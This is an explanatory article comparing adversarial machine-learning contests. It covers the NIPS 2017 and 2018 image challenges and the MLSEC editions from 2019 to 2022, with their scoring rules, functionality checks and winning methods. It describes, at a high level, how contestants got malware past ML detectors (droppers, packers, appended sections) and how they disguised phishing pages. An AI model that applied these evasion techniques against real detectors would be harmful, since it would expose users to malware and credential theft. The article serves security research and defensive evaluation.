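# The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) compared with other adversarial machine learning contests

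## Background and the image-classifier contests of 2017 and 2018

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) was a public contest held annually from 2019 to 2022. In its first three years, contestants altered real malware so that machine-learning detectors would classify it as harmless but it would still work. The first edition opened in August 2019 at the AI Village, the part of the DEF CON hacker convention devoted to AI, according to CUJO AI (2020), a security company that helped run the later editions. Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) announced an additional track on phishing pages for the 2021 contest. The fourth edition dropped malware and covered phishing pages and face recognition, according to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022).

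Researchers hold contests of this kind because a defence tested only by its author may fail against attacks the author did not think of. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) explains that ordinary accuracy is easy to measure because the test images come from the same source as the training images, whereas an attacker sends inputs from a distribution the defender does not know. A mathematical proof could show that a defence works, but deep networks are hard to analyse. A contest provides weaker evidence than a proof but stronger evidence than the author's own tests, because independent teams build the attacks and want to win. Later evidence supports this reasoning. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that researchers bypassed over 50 defences from leading machine-learning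 venues, which others had developed, with attacks fitted to the defence.

### Terms and four questions

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model misjudge it. An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model but not the model itself. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as "banana" for a photograph of a dog, and non-targeted if any wrong answer will do. Image contests often set a perturbation budget, the largest change they allow, usually as a limit on how much any pixel's value may change.

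Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box setting they can inspect the model's code and weights, while in a black-box setting they can see at most its outputs. A query means submitting one input to a model to see its verdict. Attackers who may not query the target model have to rely on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made against one model to work on others. Kurakin and colleagues put the share that transfers between a few percent and almost 100%, depending on the models and the data.

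The contests can be compared by what the attackers may change, how the organisers check that an attack is valid, what the attackers know about the target, and how close the target is to a product in use. An attack is valid if the altered input is still the kind of thing it was. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, the announcement of the first MLSEC, points out that an image with a slightly changed pixel is still an image, while a program with a changed byte may no longer run. MLSEC therefore had a functionality rule, which required altered malware to behave as the original did.

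### The NIPS 2017 contest

Google Brain organised the 2017 contest for NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Teams submitted programs rather than altered images, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on their own machines. The three tracks had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences in the final round. All of them worked on photographs in the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection for training classifiers. To keep teams from tuning their programs to familiar pictures, the organisers gathered new ones, labelled them with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 for development and kept the 5,000 used in the final round secret.

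The organisers split the images into batches of 100 and randomly assigned each batch a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255, the full range of a pixel's colour value. An attack program received the images and the budget and had 500 seconds to return altered versions. The contest was strictly black-box, so the program could not query the defences and had to work on classifiers its makers knew almost nothing about.

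One step in the procedure matters more for the comparison with MLSEC than any other. Before a defence received an altered image, the organisers projected that image back into the allowed range. If $x_i$ is the original value of pixel $i$, $x'_i$ the value that the attack program returned and $\varepsilon$ the budget, the defence received

$$\tilde{x}_i = \min\bigl(x_i + \varepsilon,\ \max(x_i - \varepsilon,\ x'_i)\bigr).$$

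If a pixel had the value 100 and an attack could change it by at most 8, the final value had to be between 92 and 108. If a team's program returned 120, the organisers' code changed it to 108. This guaranteed that every attack was valid, so nobody had to look at the pictures, and no team could gain by exceeding the limit.

The arithmetic guaranteed only the size of the change. It is a fairly safe assumption that such a small change leaves a photograph recognisable. Resistance to changes within the limit does not imply resistance to changes outside it. Kurakin and colleagues noted that models hardened against small changes to every pixel may still fail when someone alters the background heavily. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, therefore call robustness within such limits necessary but not sufficient.

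#### Average and worst case

A defence earned one point for each altered image that it classified correctly. With $A$ for the set of attacks, $N$ for the number of images, $a(I_k)$ for image $k$ as attack $a$ altered it, and $y_k$ for its true label, the score of a defence $d$ was

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \bigl[\, d(a(I_k)) = y_k \,\bigr],$$

where the square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Attacks earned points in the opposite way, one for each image on which a defence went wrong. After the contest the organisers also worked out a worst-case score, which played no part in the ranking. For a defence it is the accuracy against whichever single attack hurt it most:

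$$\text{worst}(d) = \frac{1}{N} \min_{a \in A} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \bigl[\, d(a(I_k)) = y_k \,\bigr].$$

A defence can have a higher average accuracy than another but a much lower worst-case accuracy. In a hypothetical contest, three attacks each alter 100 images. Defence P classifies 98, 97 and 15 of them correctly, for an average of 70% and a worst case of 15%. Defence Q classifies 66, 63 and 60 correctly, for an average of 63% and a worst case of 60%. P wins on its average, although an attacker who can choose the method could make it misclassify 85 images, compared with 40 for Q.

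With many attacks in the pool, the average hides a weakness even better. The winner's raw score and final score together imply that 145 attacks counted in the final, so a defence that failed on every single image from one of them lost less than 0.7 percentage points. The results that Kurakin and colleagues published look as one would expect from such a rule:

| Rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
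|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The entry in 24th place had the best worst-case score, although its average accuracy was about eight points below the winner's. Even that entry misclassified nearly half of the images from the attack that was most effective against it. The best non-targeted attack succeeded 78.2% of the time on average, but only 13.6% of the time against the defence that resisted it best. The best targeted attack averaged 40.2%, and every targeted attack had a worst-case score of zero. The defences' averages included these much weaker targeted attacks, so figures such as 95.3% somewhat overstate how robust the defences were.

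### How the winning entries worked

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. Its attack addressed a problem with transfer. A classifier's loss function $J(x, y)$ is large when the model gives the correct label $y$ a low probability, and the gradient of $J$ gives the pixel changes that raise the loss fastest. An attacker with a substitute model can take one full-sized step along the gradient. The result transfers tolerably but is weak, because the gradient is reliable only close to the starting image. Taking many small steps, with a fresh gradient each time, defeats the substitute almost every time, but the result fits that model so closely that it transfers badly.

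Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, kept the small steps and added a memory of earlier gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{\varepsilon}{T}\, \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $\mu$ sets how much of the accumulated gradient $g_t$ carries over. The sign function limits each pixel's change to $\varepsilon/T$ per step, so the total change after $T$ steps cannot exceed the budget $\varepsilon$. If $\mu$ is zero, this is the plain step-by-step method. With a larger $\mu$, directions that recur add up and those that keep reversing cancel out, so the path depends less on the peculiarities of the substitute model.

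The team made adversarial examples against one classifier, Inception v3, and tested them on another, Inception v4. The single step succeeded on 28.2% of images, small steps without momentum on 22.8%, and the momentum method on 48.8%. Hardened models were much more difficult to fool. Momentum alone succeeded on 7.8% of images against a model whose training had included adversarial examples from several others. For the non-targeted track, the team therefore attacked eight models at once, including hardened ones, because an image that fools all eight is more likely to fool another model. The attack used a weighted average of the raw class scores that the models compute before turning them into probabilities.

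TSAIL's defence was a denoiser, a neural network in front of the classifier that estimates the adversarial noise in an image and subtracts it. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained such a network in the obvious way, to make the cleaned image match the original pixel by pixel. This reduced the noise but hardly helped. In one test with a budget of 4 out of 255, the classifier's accuracy rose from 14.5% without a defence to just 20.0%. The little noise that remained grew from layer to layer inside the classifier until it changed the answer. So the team compared the classifier's responses and no longer the pixels. If $x$ is the original image, $\hat{x}$ the cleaned one and $f_l$ the classifier's output at a late layer $l$, training minimised

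$$L = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \rVert_1 .$$

The denoiser thus learned to remove the noise that mattered to the classification.

The denoiser defense failed against attackers who knew its design. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, used the team's released code and trained models and treated the denoiser and classifier as one network. A standard attack cut accuracy to 0% at a perturbation limit of 4 out of 255, the smallest in the contest, and a targeted version produced the chosen wrong label every time. Existing techniques were enough because the denoiser contains no randomness and gradients pass straight through it.

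The two sides disagreed about which attackers matter. Liao and colleagues held that white-box attacks are less likely in practical systems and that resistance to black-box attacks is the more desirable goal. They acknowledged in a footnote that their own "white-box" tests used what Carlini had called an oblivious attacker, one who knew the classifier but was unaware of the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini answered that security against oblivious attackers is of no practical use, because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. They added that even a black-box attacker may know which defence is running and lack only its exact parameters. Their argument is the stronger one. Their result limits what the contest's 95.3% can mean but does not overturn it, since contest attackers could neither see the weights nor query the model. The figure measured resistance to general-purpose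 attacks by attackers who did not know the defence, and one of them had already brought the winner down to 11.8%.

### The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

One successor, the CAAD contest of 2018, kept almost the same rules, according to *CAAD 2018* (2018), an account by the winners of its two attack tracks. The Adversarial Vision Challenge of the same year changed the rules. Its organisers came from the University of Tübingen, Google Brain, Pennsylvania State University and the Swiss university EPFL, and one of them, Alexey Kurakin, had also run the 2017 contest. In their proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) wrote that the weakness of the earlier design was that attacks that cannot query a model have to be generic, which makes them much easier to withstand than attacks made for a particular model.

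The new rules allowed up to 1,000 queries for each image. The reply was only the label that the model chose, without probabilities or gradients, which the organisers considered closer to the position of someone attacking a deployed system. There was no fixed budget either. An attack had to find the smallest change that produced an error, and the organisers measured that change by its $L_2$ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. For a model $m$ the score was

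$$\text{ModelScore}(m) = \operatorname*{median}_{s \in S}\ \min_{a \in A_5} \lVert s - \hat{s}_a \rVert_2 ,$$

where $S$ is the set of test images, $A_5$ the five best attacks at the time and $\hat{s}_a$ the altered image that attack $a$ found for image $s$. A higher score was better for a model, and attacks competed for the lowest median distance. Validity again needed no judge: a crude, conspicuous change was legal but cost the attacker points.

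Because the formula used a minimum, the ranking reflected each defence's worst case among five attacks. A defence could no longer offset a very poor result against one attack with good results against many weak ones. However, because the score was a median, up to half of the images could be far more fragile than it suggests. Hosting queries also took a lot of computation. The organisers calculated that a full tournament of 100 attacks and 100 models on 200 images would take up to 925 days on a single graphics processor, so they eliminated weak entries in rounds.

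The results chapter, *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), counts 352 participants in the defence track, 96 in the untargeted attack track and 63 in the targeted one. The winning defence used the method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), and attackers needed changes 11.41% larger on average to defeat it than to defeat the runner-up. Although attackers could query the defences, attacks transferred from other models remained important. According to *Guessing Smart* (2018), whose method came second in the targeted track, most winners started from adversarial examples made against large groups of hardened models. When the organisers later gave attackers full access to the three best defences, those defences kept only a small part of their improvement over the baselines.

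In both contests, teams attacked classifiers that other teams had built for the event, rather than products. The 2018 classifiers sorted 64-by-64-pixel images into 200 classes.

### Image robustness since the contests

Both contests have ended, and standing leaderboards with a fixed set of attacks now serve much of their purpose. The best known, RobustBench, tests models with AutoAttack, a combination of four attack methods. Bunzel (2026) reviewed the leaderboard's 186 hardened models in *VanillaBench*. The best ImageNet model classifies 78.80% of unaltered images correctly, and 62.12% under attack with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The best ordinary classifier reaches 91.0% on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes, the best hardened model classifies 75.28% correctly under attack with a limit of 8/255. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

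An accuracy of 62% is real progress over the 2017 denoiser, which fell to 0% at the same budget. But nearly four in ten images are still misclassified at the mildest setting of a contest held nine years ago, and the protection reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Rando and colleagues describe even this "toy" problem as largely unsolved after a decade of research.

The 2018 organisers also hoped that more robust models would bring machine vision closer to human vision. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with 1,008 generated images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On images designed to make a given classifier disagree with another, its label matched a person's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, about the rate expected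 by chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched that person's choice at least 85% of the time.

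## MLSEC's rule that altered malware must still work, 2019 to 2022

The image contests could guarantee that attacks were valid by limiting the size of the changes, but this would not have worked for programs. Changing one byte may break a Windows program, while adding a million bytes to the end of the file may not affect what it does. The MLSEC organisers therefore ran the altered files and compared their behaviour with the originals', and the rankings came to depend on how well this check worked.

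### Why a program is harder to alter than a picture

*Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2020) describes the parts of a Windows executable, which begins with headers. The oldest header remains for compatibility with DOS, and modern systems use only two of its values, a marker and a pointer to the main header. If either is wrong, Windows treats the file as corrupt and will not run it. The later headers specify which processor the program is for and where to find structures such as the list of functions it imports from system libraries. The sections follow the headers and hold the program's code and data.

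Other parts of the file have no effect on most programs. Padding fills the space between sections, and extra data can follow the last one. A static detector, which judges a file without running it, may still count those bytes. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "semantic gap" for this mismatch between the content a detector draws its features from and the content the running program uses. Attackers like these areas because they can fill them without understanding the malware's code.

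Detectors usually work on features computed from a file. The standard one for MLSEC was trained on EMBER, a public dataset of features taken from Windows programs, and it turns each file into 2,381 numbers. They describe, among other things, how often each byte value occurs, the names and sizes of the sections, and the imported functions. Let $\varphi(z)$ be the features of a file $z$, $h$ the detector and $B(z)$ what the program does when it runs. An attack on paper only has to find a list of numbers $x'$ that the detector classifies as harmless. A real attack has to find a file $z'$ such that

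$$h(\varphi(z')) = \text{harmless} \quad\text{and}\quad B(z') = B(z).$$

There may be no file whose features equal $x'$, and if there is one, it may not run. Suppose that 300 of a file's 1,000 bytes are zeros, and that the detector would classify the file as benign if the share of zeros were 10% instead of 30%. In the feature vector, the attacker only has to change that one number. In the file itself, an attacker who must keep the original bytes has to add 2,000 non-zero bytes, which triples the file's size, changes the share of every other byte value and may add a section. Any of these changes can raise the detector's malware score again.

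Much of the early research never produced an altered malicious file. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) discusses one such attack, which evaded an Android detector 50% to 84% of the time. The paper's own program altered real Windows files, and the only feedback it received was whether the detector flagged the result. In one test on ransomware, it succeeded with 12% of files. The two success rates don't show how much harder evasion is with real files, because the detectors differed and so did the attackers' knowledge of them. The program chose from a list of changes meant to keep the files working, but even with these changes, the team reported difficulty guaranteeing that the altered files still worked.

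### A contest on feature vectors

The Robust Malware Detection Challenge was held with a workshop at the KDD data-mining conference in 2019. Its dataset contained feature vectors and "not the actual binaries", according to the organisers' description, ALFA-group's *Robust Malware Detection Challenge*. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab sponsored the contest, according to TU Delft's *Victory at the Robust Malware Detection Challenge*.

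*The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* (Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2020), a joint paper by the organisers and the winners, sets out the challenge's rules. The challenge represented each program as a list of 22,761 bits, one for each Windows function that appeared in the dataset, with a 1 if the program imported that function. Attackers received the lists for 3,800 malicious programs and could change a 0 to a 1 but not the reverse. The organisers reasoned that adding an import should not stop malware from working, whereas removing one might. Simple arithmetic was therefore enough to check that an entry obeyed the rules, as with the projection of pixels at NIPS 2017, and no one had to build or run a program.

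Nine teams took part, submitting four sets of altered vectors and five defences. Neither side knew what the other had built. The results show how far an attack on paper can drift from anything that resembles a program:

| Attack | Evasion of a model with no defence | Evasion of the submitted defence that resisted best |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered malware | 6.9% | 5.4% |
| GRAMS (winner) | 93.9% | 2.0% |
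| ENA | 84.7% | 1.6% |
| AGA | 94.2% | 0.0% |
| GwT | 100.0% | 0.0% |

AGA and GwT almost always fooled the undefended model but never fooled any of the submitted defences. Verwer and colleagues explain that such attacks can end up at anomalous points, such as a vector of all 1s, which would represent a program that imports all 22,761 functions. The challenge ranked attacks by their lowest evasion rate, so a team that submitted the malware unchanged would have won.

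Two defences used neural networks with no negative weights. In such a network, adding a feature can never lower the malware score, and the rules banned removing features, so no permitted attack could help the attacker. One of the two tied for first place in the defence track, although it was less accurate on unaltered files than the other winner. The guarantee no longer holds if attackers can hide features, as they can in real files by compressing or encrypting the malicious part. One of the three targets in MLSEC 2019 was also a network with no negative weights, and contestants got all 50 files past it.

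### The 2019 contest

MLSEC began in October 2018, when Hyrum Anderson approached Zoltan Balazs after Balazs had given a conference talk. Anderson, the lead author of the 2018 paper, worked at the security company Endgame, and Balazs was at MRG Effitas, a firm that tests antivirus products. According to MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, Endgame would supply the detectors, and MRG Effitas would host the malware and build the submission site. A third company, VMRay, provided the sandbox, an isolated computer that runs a program and records its behaviour.

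Contestants received 50 malicious Windows files and the code and weights of three detectors, so the attack was white-box. The detectors were MalConv, a neural network that works directly on a file's bytes; a version of MalConv with non-negative weights; and the EMBER model, a set of decision trees. Contestants earned a point for each detector that a working file evaded, for a maximum of 150. Elastic required the winner to publish their method to receive the prize, a graphics card.

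About 70 people registered, and 11 evaded at least one detector. William Fleshman reached 150 points on the afternoon of 28 August, and another contestant did the same a few hours later. The organisers took some days to confirm that Fleshman's files were valid and that he had won. According to MRG Effitas, contestants mostly added harmless content, at the end of the file or in new sections copied from legitimate programs, or used a packer, which compresses a program and unpacks it when it runs.

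The second-placed team, from the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, published a more detailed account in *Shallow Security* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2019). The requirement to keep the malware working ruled out several changes that fooled the detectors. Copying header values from harmless programs left the malware working, but got only six files past all three models. A less common packer combined with added data fooled every model, but some of the packed programs no longer ran properly. The team avoided that problem by hiding each file inside a second program that would write it out and start it. The ready-made tool for this produced files above the contest's 5 MB limit, so the team wrote a smaller one and scored all 150 points.

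The functionality rule limited what a file did but, apart from the cap on file size, not how much of it changed. Ceschin and colleagues could therefore leave the malware intact and give the detectors a different program to classify. An image contest would have rejected the equivalent, a new picture with the old one concealed inside it, because almost every pixel would have changed by more than the rules allowed.

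### How the sandbox check worked

According to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), before the 2020 contest the organisers selected malware that all the detectors flagged and that left the same traces, known as indicators of compromise, each time it ran in the sandbox. A file that behaved differently from run to run would have been unsuitable, because even an unaltered copy might have failed the comparison.

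A contestant then uploaded the altered files. The detectors classified each one, the sandbox ran it, and the system compared its indicators with those of the original. If $z_i$ is the original file, $z'_i$ the altered one, $M$ the set of detectors and $B$ the recorded indicators, the score was

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \bigl[B(z'_i) = B(z_i)\bigr] \sum_{m \in M} \bigl[m(z'_i) = \text{harmless}\bigr],$$

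where each square bracket is again 1 if true and 0 if false. The comparison of behaviour multiplies everything else. A file that fooled all three detectors earned three points if the indicators matched and none if they did not, so a single wrong result from the sandbox mattered more than a wrong result from any one detector.

Matching indicators are also only evidence of the same behaviour, because the sandbox records one run on one machine. Demetrio and colleagues point out that many malicious programs can detect a virtual machine and delay their activity, which makes the check less reliable. They also note that the operator has to restore the machine to a clean state after each run, which makes the check slow.

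MRG Effitas admits that during the first three weeks of the 2019 contest the checking system marked valid files as invalid and invalid files as valid, and some contestants wrongly believed for days that they had the maximum score. Ceschin and colleagues recall that the organisers reset the scoreboard many times. ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world* reported 133 points for the antivirus company's contestant, Jakub Debski, but noted that the score might change because of problems with the testing environment.

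### The winner who changed in 2020

In 2020 the organisers let teams submit their own detectors, and attackers could query only two of the three targets. If two attackers tied on points, the one who had used fewer queries won. Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin, from the Brazilian team, reached 150 points on 6 September. In the last hours of the contest Ryan Reeves overtook them with fewer queries, and the organisers declared him the winner.

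The rules required winners to publish their methods. When Reeves submitted his, the organiser was struck by how simple the tricks were and then discovered that the sandbox check had stopped working. For the last five days, the system had accepted every file as valid, even those that crashed. A fix for a small, intermittent fault had caused the error. After the correction, Ceschin and Botacin were first, and the entrant who wrote Embrace The Red's *Participating in the Microsoft Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition* moved from third place to second. The publication rule had served as a second, human check on validity.

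About 60 people registered, and five got a working file past at least one detector. SECRET (2020), the Brazilian team's research group, saved queries by testing each file in its own sandbox before submitting it. Some of the first submissions still failed. One of the 50 files was a library, which Windows cannot start directly. The team's outer program tried to launch it like any other file, so it would have done nothing on a victim's computer, and the contest's sandbox correctly rejected it.

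### Kaspersky's 180 points in 2021

The 2021 contest had six detectors, so the maximum score rose to 300. Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, entered a team of two data scientists and a security expert. They trained a neural network on EMBER, calculated which feature changes would make it classify each file as harmless, and then added bytes or sections to produce files with those features. The files fooled Kaspersky's own network and other types of model trained on the same data, but five of the six contest detectors still flagged them.

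The team then made each malicious file resemble a particular harmless Windows program by altering headers, imports and the table that tells Windows where parts of the program are. Based on the detectors' results alone, the altered files would have scored about 180 points, enough for second place. Kaspersky had described these changes as risky. Because of technical problems with the contest's testing system, the team had to check the files' behaviour on its own machines, which differed from the contest's. Some of the altered files failed the official check, and the team finished sixth.

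This is the clearest case in MLSEC's history of an attack that looked strong until someone ran the files. It doesn't show how many files were actually broken, because some may have failed only because the two test systems differed.

### Web pages and faces

The 2021 edition also applied the idea behind the functionality rule to phishing pages, which imitate legitimate websites to collect passwords. The task was to change the code of ten artificial pages so that seven detectors each gave a phishing probability below 0.1, while the pages looked exactly as before. The organisers opened both versions of each page in a browser, took screenshots and compared their hashes, which are short codes computed from the image data. The hashes either matched or did not, so nobody had to judge similarity. This check covered only appearance, so it couldn't establish that a login form still sent the password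 to the attacker.

CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) explains that the organisers added the track because web pages are easier to modify than programs, so more people could take part. Nine did, and four of them scored the full 70 points. Kaspersky won with 320 queries, ahead of a team that used 343. The organisers' testers had needed about 5,000, although they knew something about how the system worked. The successful entries stored the encoded phishing page among harmless text and had the browser decode it.

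Exact comparison of screenshots also caused errors. Reeves, who came third, had to abandon one approach because the browser drew the page slightly differently. One of Kaspersky's pages failed because it loaded too slowly for the screenshot, so the team had to find a more compact encoding.

In 2022 the organisers trained some of the detectors on pages as the browser builds them, which countered the previous year's trick. Gao, Ampel and Samtani (2024), in *Evading Anti-Phishing Models*, began with that trick and earned 20 of 80 points. They then placed the phishing page on top of a harmless one. This brought 67 of the 80 detector scores below the threshold, but four of the ten pages failed the rendering check, so the team scored only 46 points and came third.

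The face-recognition track of 2022 had no such test. Contestants received photographs of ten celebrities and had to alter each so that a model would recognise it as each of the other nine, which made 90 images. The site displayed the model's confidence in the wrong identity and the altered image's similarity to the original. According to CUJO AI, only confidence counted and similarity was there for information. Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022), from the company that prepared the track, describes judging based on both measures, but the scores it lists support CUJO AI's version:

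| Place | Contestant | Confidence (of 90) | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alexander Meinke | 89.999912 | 54.27 |
| 2 | Zhe Zhao's team | 89.999494 | 48.72 |
| 3 | Niklas Bunzel and Lukas Graner | 89.998329 | 57.69 |
| 4 | Jérôme Rony | 89.984533 | 61.05 |

The final ranking matches the order of the confidence scores exactly, and the entry with the highest similarity came fourth. Meinke started by pasting part of the target's face into the original photograph. If enough of a face comes from another person, it is debatable whether a model that names that person has made a mistake. The NIPS contest had ruled this out by limiting how much an image could be changed, as had MLSEC's malware and phishing tracks with their checks. CUJO AI conceded that a future contest could make more use of the similarity score.

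### Realism and its price

The same edition dropped the malware track. CUJO AI's report on the winners gave no reason and said only that the track might return. The three malware contests had taken a lot of work to run. Each had trouble with its testing system, and in 2020 an error in the check put the wrong person in first place. The contests used 50 files, while the final round at NIPS 2017 used 5,000 images, each of which could be validated with one line of arithmetic.

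It is less clear whether the rule discouraged people from entering. Eleven contestants scored in 2019 and five in 2020, but the easier phishing track of 2021 attracted only nine. Query counts differed far more, with contestants sending 5,654 files to the detectors in 2020 and 891,640 requests to the face-recognition system in 2022. Part of that gap comes from the rules on queries, since making more of them could lose a contestant a tiebreak in 2020 but carried no penalty in 2022.

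The rule made the contest more realistic, but only to a degree. Elastic acknowledged that real attackers more often change a program's source code or the way they compile it. Contestants had only the finished file, which made their task harder in that respect than a real attacker's.

Demetrio and colleagues propose avoiding the sandbox by permitting only changes that the file format guarantees to be harmless, such as adding data at the end of the file or in a new section that the program never runs. This rule would make a contest nearly as easy to judge as one on images, but some malware stopped working when contestants made these same changes in 2019. MRG Effitas reports that added sections made certain files useless, and Ceschin and colleagues found that some remote-control programs did not run well with data appended. A contest that relied on the file format alone would have counted those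 broken files as successful attacks.

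## MLSEC as a test of security products, and the malware contests after it

Endgame supplied the detectors for the 2019 contest and also sold its own, MalwareScore, which used machine learning to judge files before they ran. The company was therefore inviting people to practise evading the kind of software it sold. Endgame reasoned that secrecy does not make a detector secure and that defenders benefit when skilled attackers publish what they find. Elastic, which joined forces with Endgame later that year, preserves this reasoning.

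Microsoft sponsored the second edition to introduce people who had attacked image classifiers to a threat that security staff deal with routinely, and to teach security staff what it takes to protect machine learning (Microsoft, 2020). For the 2021 edition, Microsoft described the contest as a chance to attack AI systems "in a realistic setting". It cited its own survey, in which 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems.

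The 2019 targets were very different from security products, as Endgame itself pointed out. The organisers had trained them on comparatively small datasets, left out the lists of known good and bad files that a product would use, and set the thresholds so that each model flagged all 50 contest files. At those thresholds the EMBER model flagged fewer than 5 in 1,000 harmless files, but the two deep-learning models flagged more than half, which would make them unusable as products. Such a model can still be hard to evade, because a file has to look less suspicious than most legitimate programs to get past it, but contestants managed this with all 50 files.

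### The defender track of 2020

In 2020 the organisers added a defender track, in which contestants submitted detectors for others to attack. *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2020) lists the entry conditions. A detector had to flag less than 1% of the harmless files and miss less than 10% of the malware in a dataset the entrants had not seen, and it had to return each verdict within five seconds. The qualifying detector with the fewest evasions won.

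Without a limit on false alarms, a detector that flagged every file would have been unbeatable. The NIPS 2017 contest had no comparable condition. It scored defences only on altered images, so a team lost no points if its defence did worse on unaltered ones.

The time limit also made the track more realistic, since users will not wait long for a program to open, but it restricted what a detector could examine. SECRET (2020), the Paraná team's research group, argued that five seconds was too little time to extract a hidden program, like those used in its own attacks, and classify it separately. It suggested separate categories for fast and thorough detectors.

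Only two outside entries qualified, and the organisers' EMBER model was the third target. CUJO AI had hoped for more entries but conceded that it was asking people to give away a working detector, something companies normally sell.

The winner was PEberus, which Quiring and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig built from several defences. One part dealt with the semantic gap between what a detector reads and what runs. *amsqr at MLSEC-2021* (Mosquera, 2021), an account by a later contestant who borrowed some of these checks, mentions duplicate sections and extra bytes between or after sections. PEberus also combined several classifiers, so that a change that fooled one might not fool another. Its last component was a stateful defence, which keeps a record of earlier files and may therefore recognise slightly different versions of the same malware when an attacker submits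 them repeatedly.

| Detector | Evasions | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| PEberus | 65 | 23% |
| needforspeed (Federal University of Paraná) | 165 | 58% |
| EMBER baseline | 270 | 94% |

The counts come from SECRET and the rates from Quiring and colleagues. Together they imply that the rates are based on roughly 286 altered files. PEberus was clearly better than the baseline, but its lead over needforspeed is harder to interpret. Ceschin and Botacin of the Paraná team got all 50 of their files past PEberus, so they probably account for most of its 65 evasions. They knew the EMBER model from 2019 and had built needforspeed themselves, so PEberus was the only target they had to attack without inside knowledge. This may explain part of its lead. According to SECRET, the defenders' ranking may not have been representative, because it depended on how skilled the attackers were.

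Attackers in this edition saw only whether a detector flagged a file, not its score. The Paraná team needed 741 queries for its 150 evasions, about five each. In *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning*, Ceschin and Botacin (2021) argue that so few queries would not set off a typical intrusion detection system.

### Counting evasions in 2021

Six detectors qualified in 2021, and for the first time no attacker reached the maximum score. According to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021), the leading contestants got between 25 and 32 of the 50 files past every detector. Ceschin and Botacin won again, with 196 of a possible 300 evasions, and also won the defender track.

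Better detectors may not be the only reason. The contest had twice as many targets as in 2020, and the organisers had banned the winners' earlier method of writing the hidden malware to disk. Mosquera, who came second in both tracks, notes that the rules still allowed programs to unpack malware in memory. The Paraná team changed its method accordingly.

CUJO AI also reported that contestants had made almost 90,000 submissions and evaded the top detectors less than 0.2% of the time. Ceschin and Botacin's figures suggest where this number comes from. They list 162 evasions of their own detector, and the ten leading attackers made 86,860 queries between them:

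$$\frac{162}{86{,}860} \approx 0.19\%.$$

The denominator probably counts the same file several times. CUJO AI praised the winners for needing "only 1 query per two model evasions", on the basis of 600 queries, six models and 196 evasions. Taken at face value, 600 queries for 196 evasions is about three queries per evasion. The organisers' ratio works only if sending one file to all six detectors counts as a single query, which turns the 600 queries into 100 files and gives about two evasions for each. If the other contestants' queries also count each detector separately, and they spread them evenly, each detector saw about 14,500 files. The evasion rate for the winning detector is then

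$$\frac{162}{86{,}860 / 6} \approx 1.1\%.$$

Even the corrected rate is a poor measure of security, because every failed attempt lowers it. One contestant made 55,701 of the queries and finished with 114 evasions. Dividing PEberus's 65 evasions by all the checks that contestants ran in 2020 would likewise give a few percent at most, instead of 23%. The best team's success with 196 of 300 combinations of file and detector is more relevant to a company that expects a capable attacker.

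The number of queries also partly reflects the contestants' equipment. Mosquera used 3,004 queries for 167 evasions, which he attributed to not having a sandbox at home. He had to send files to the organisers to find out whether they still worked, and wait an hour between submissions. The Paraná team could test files on its own system first.

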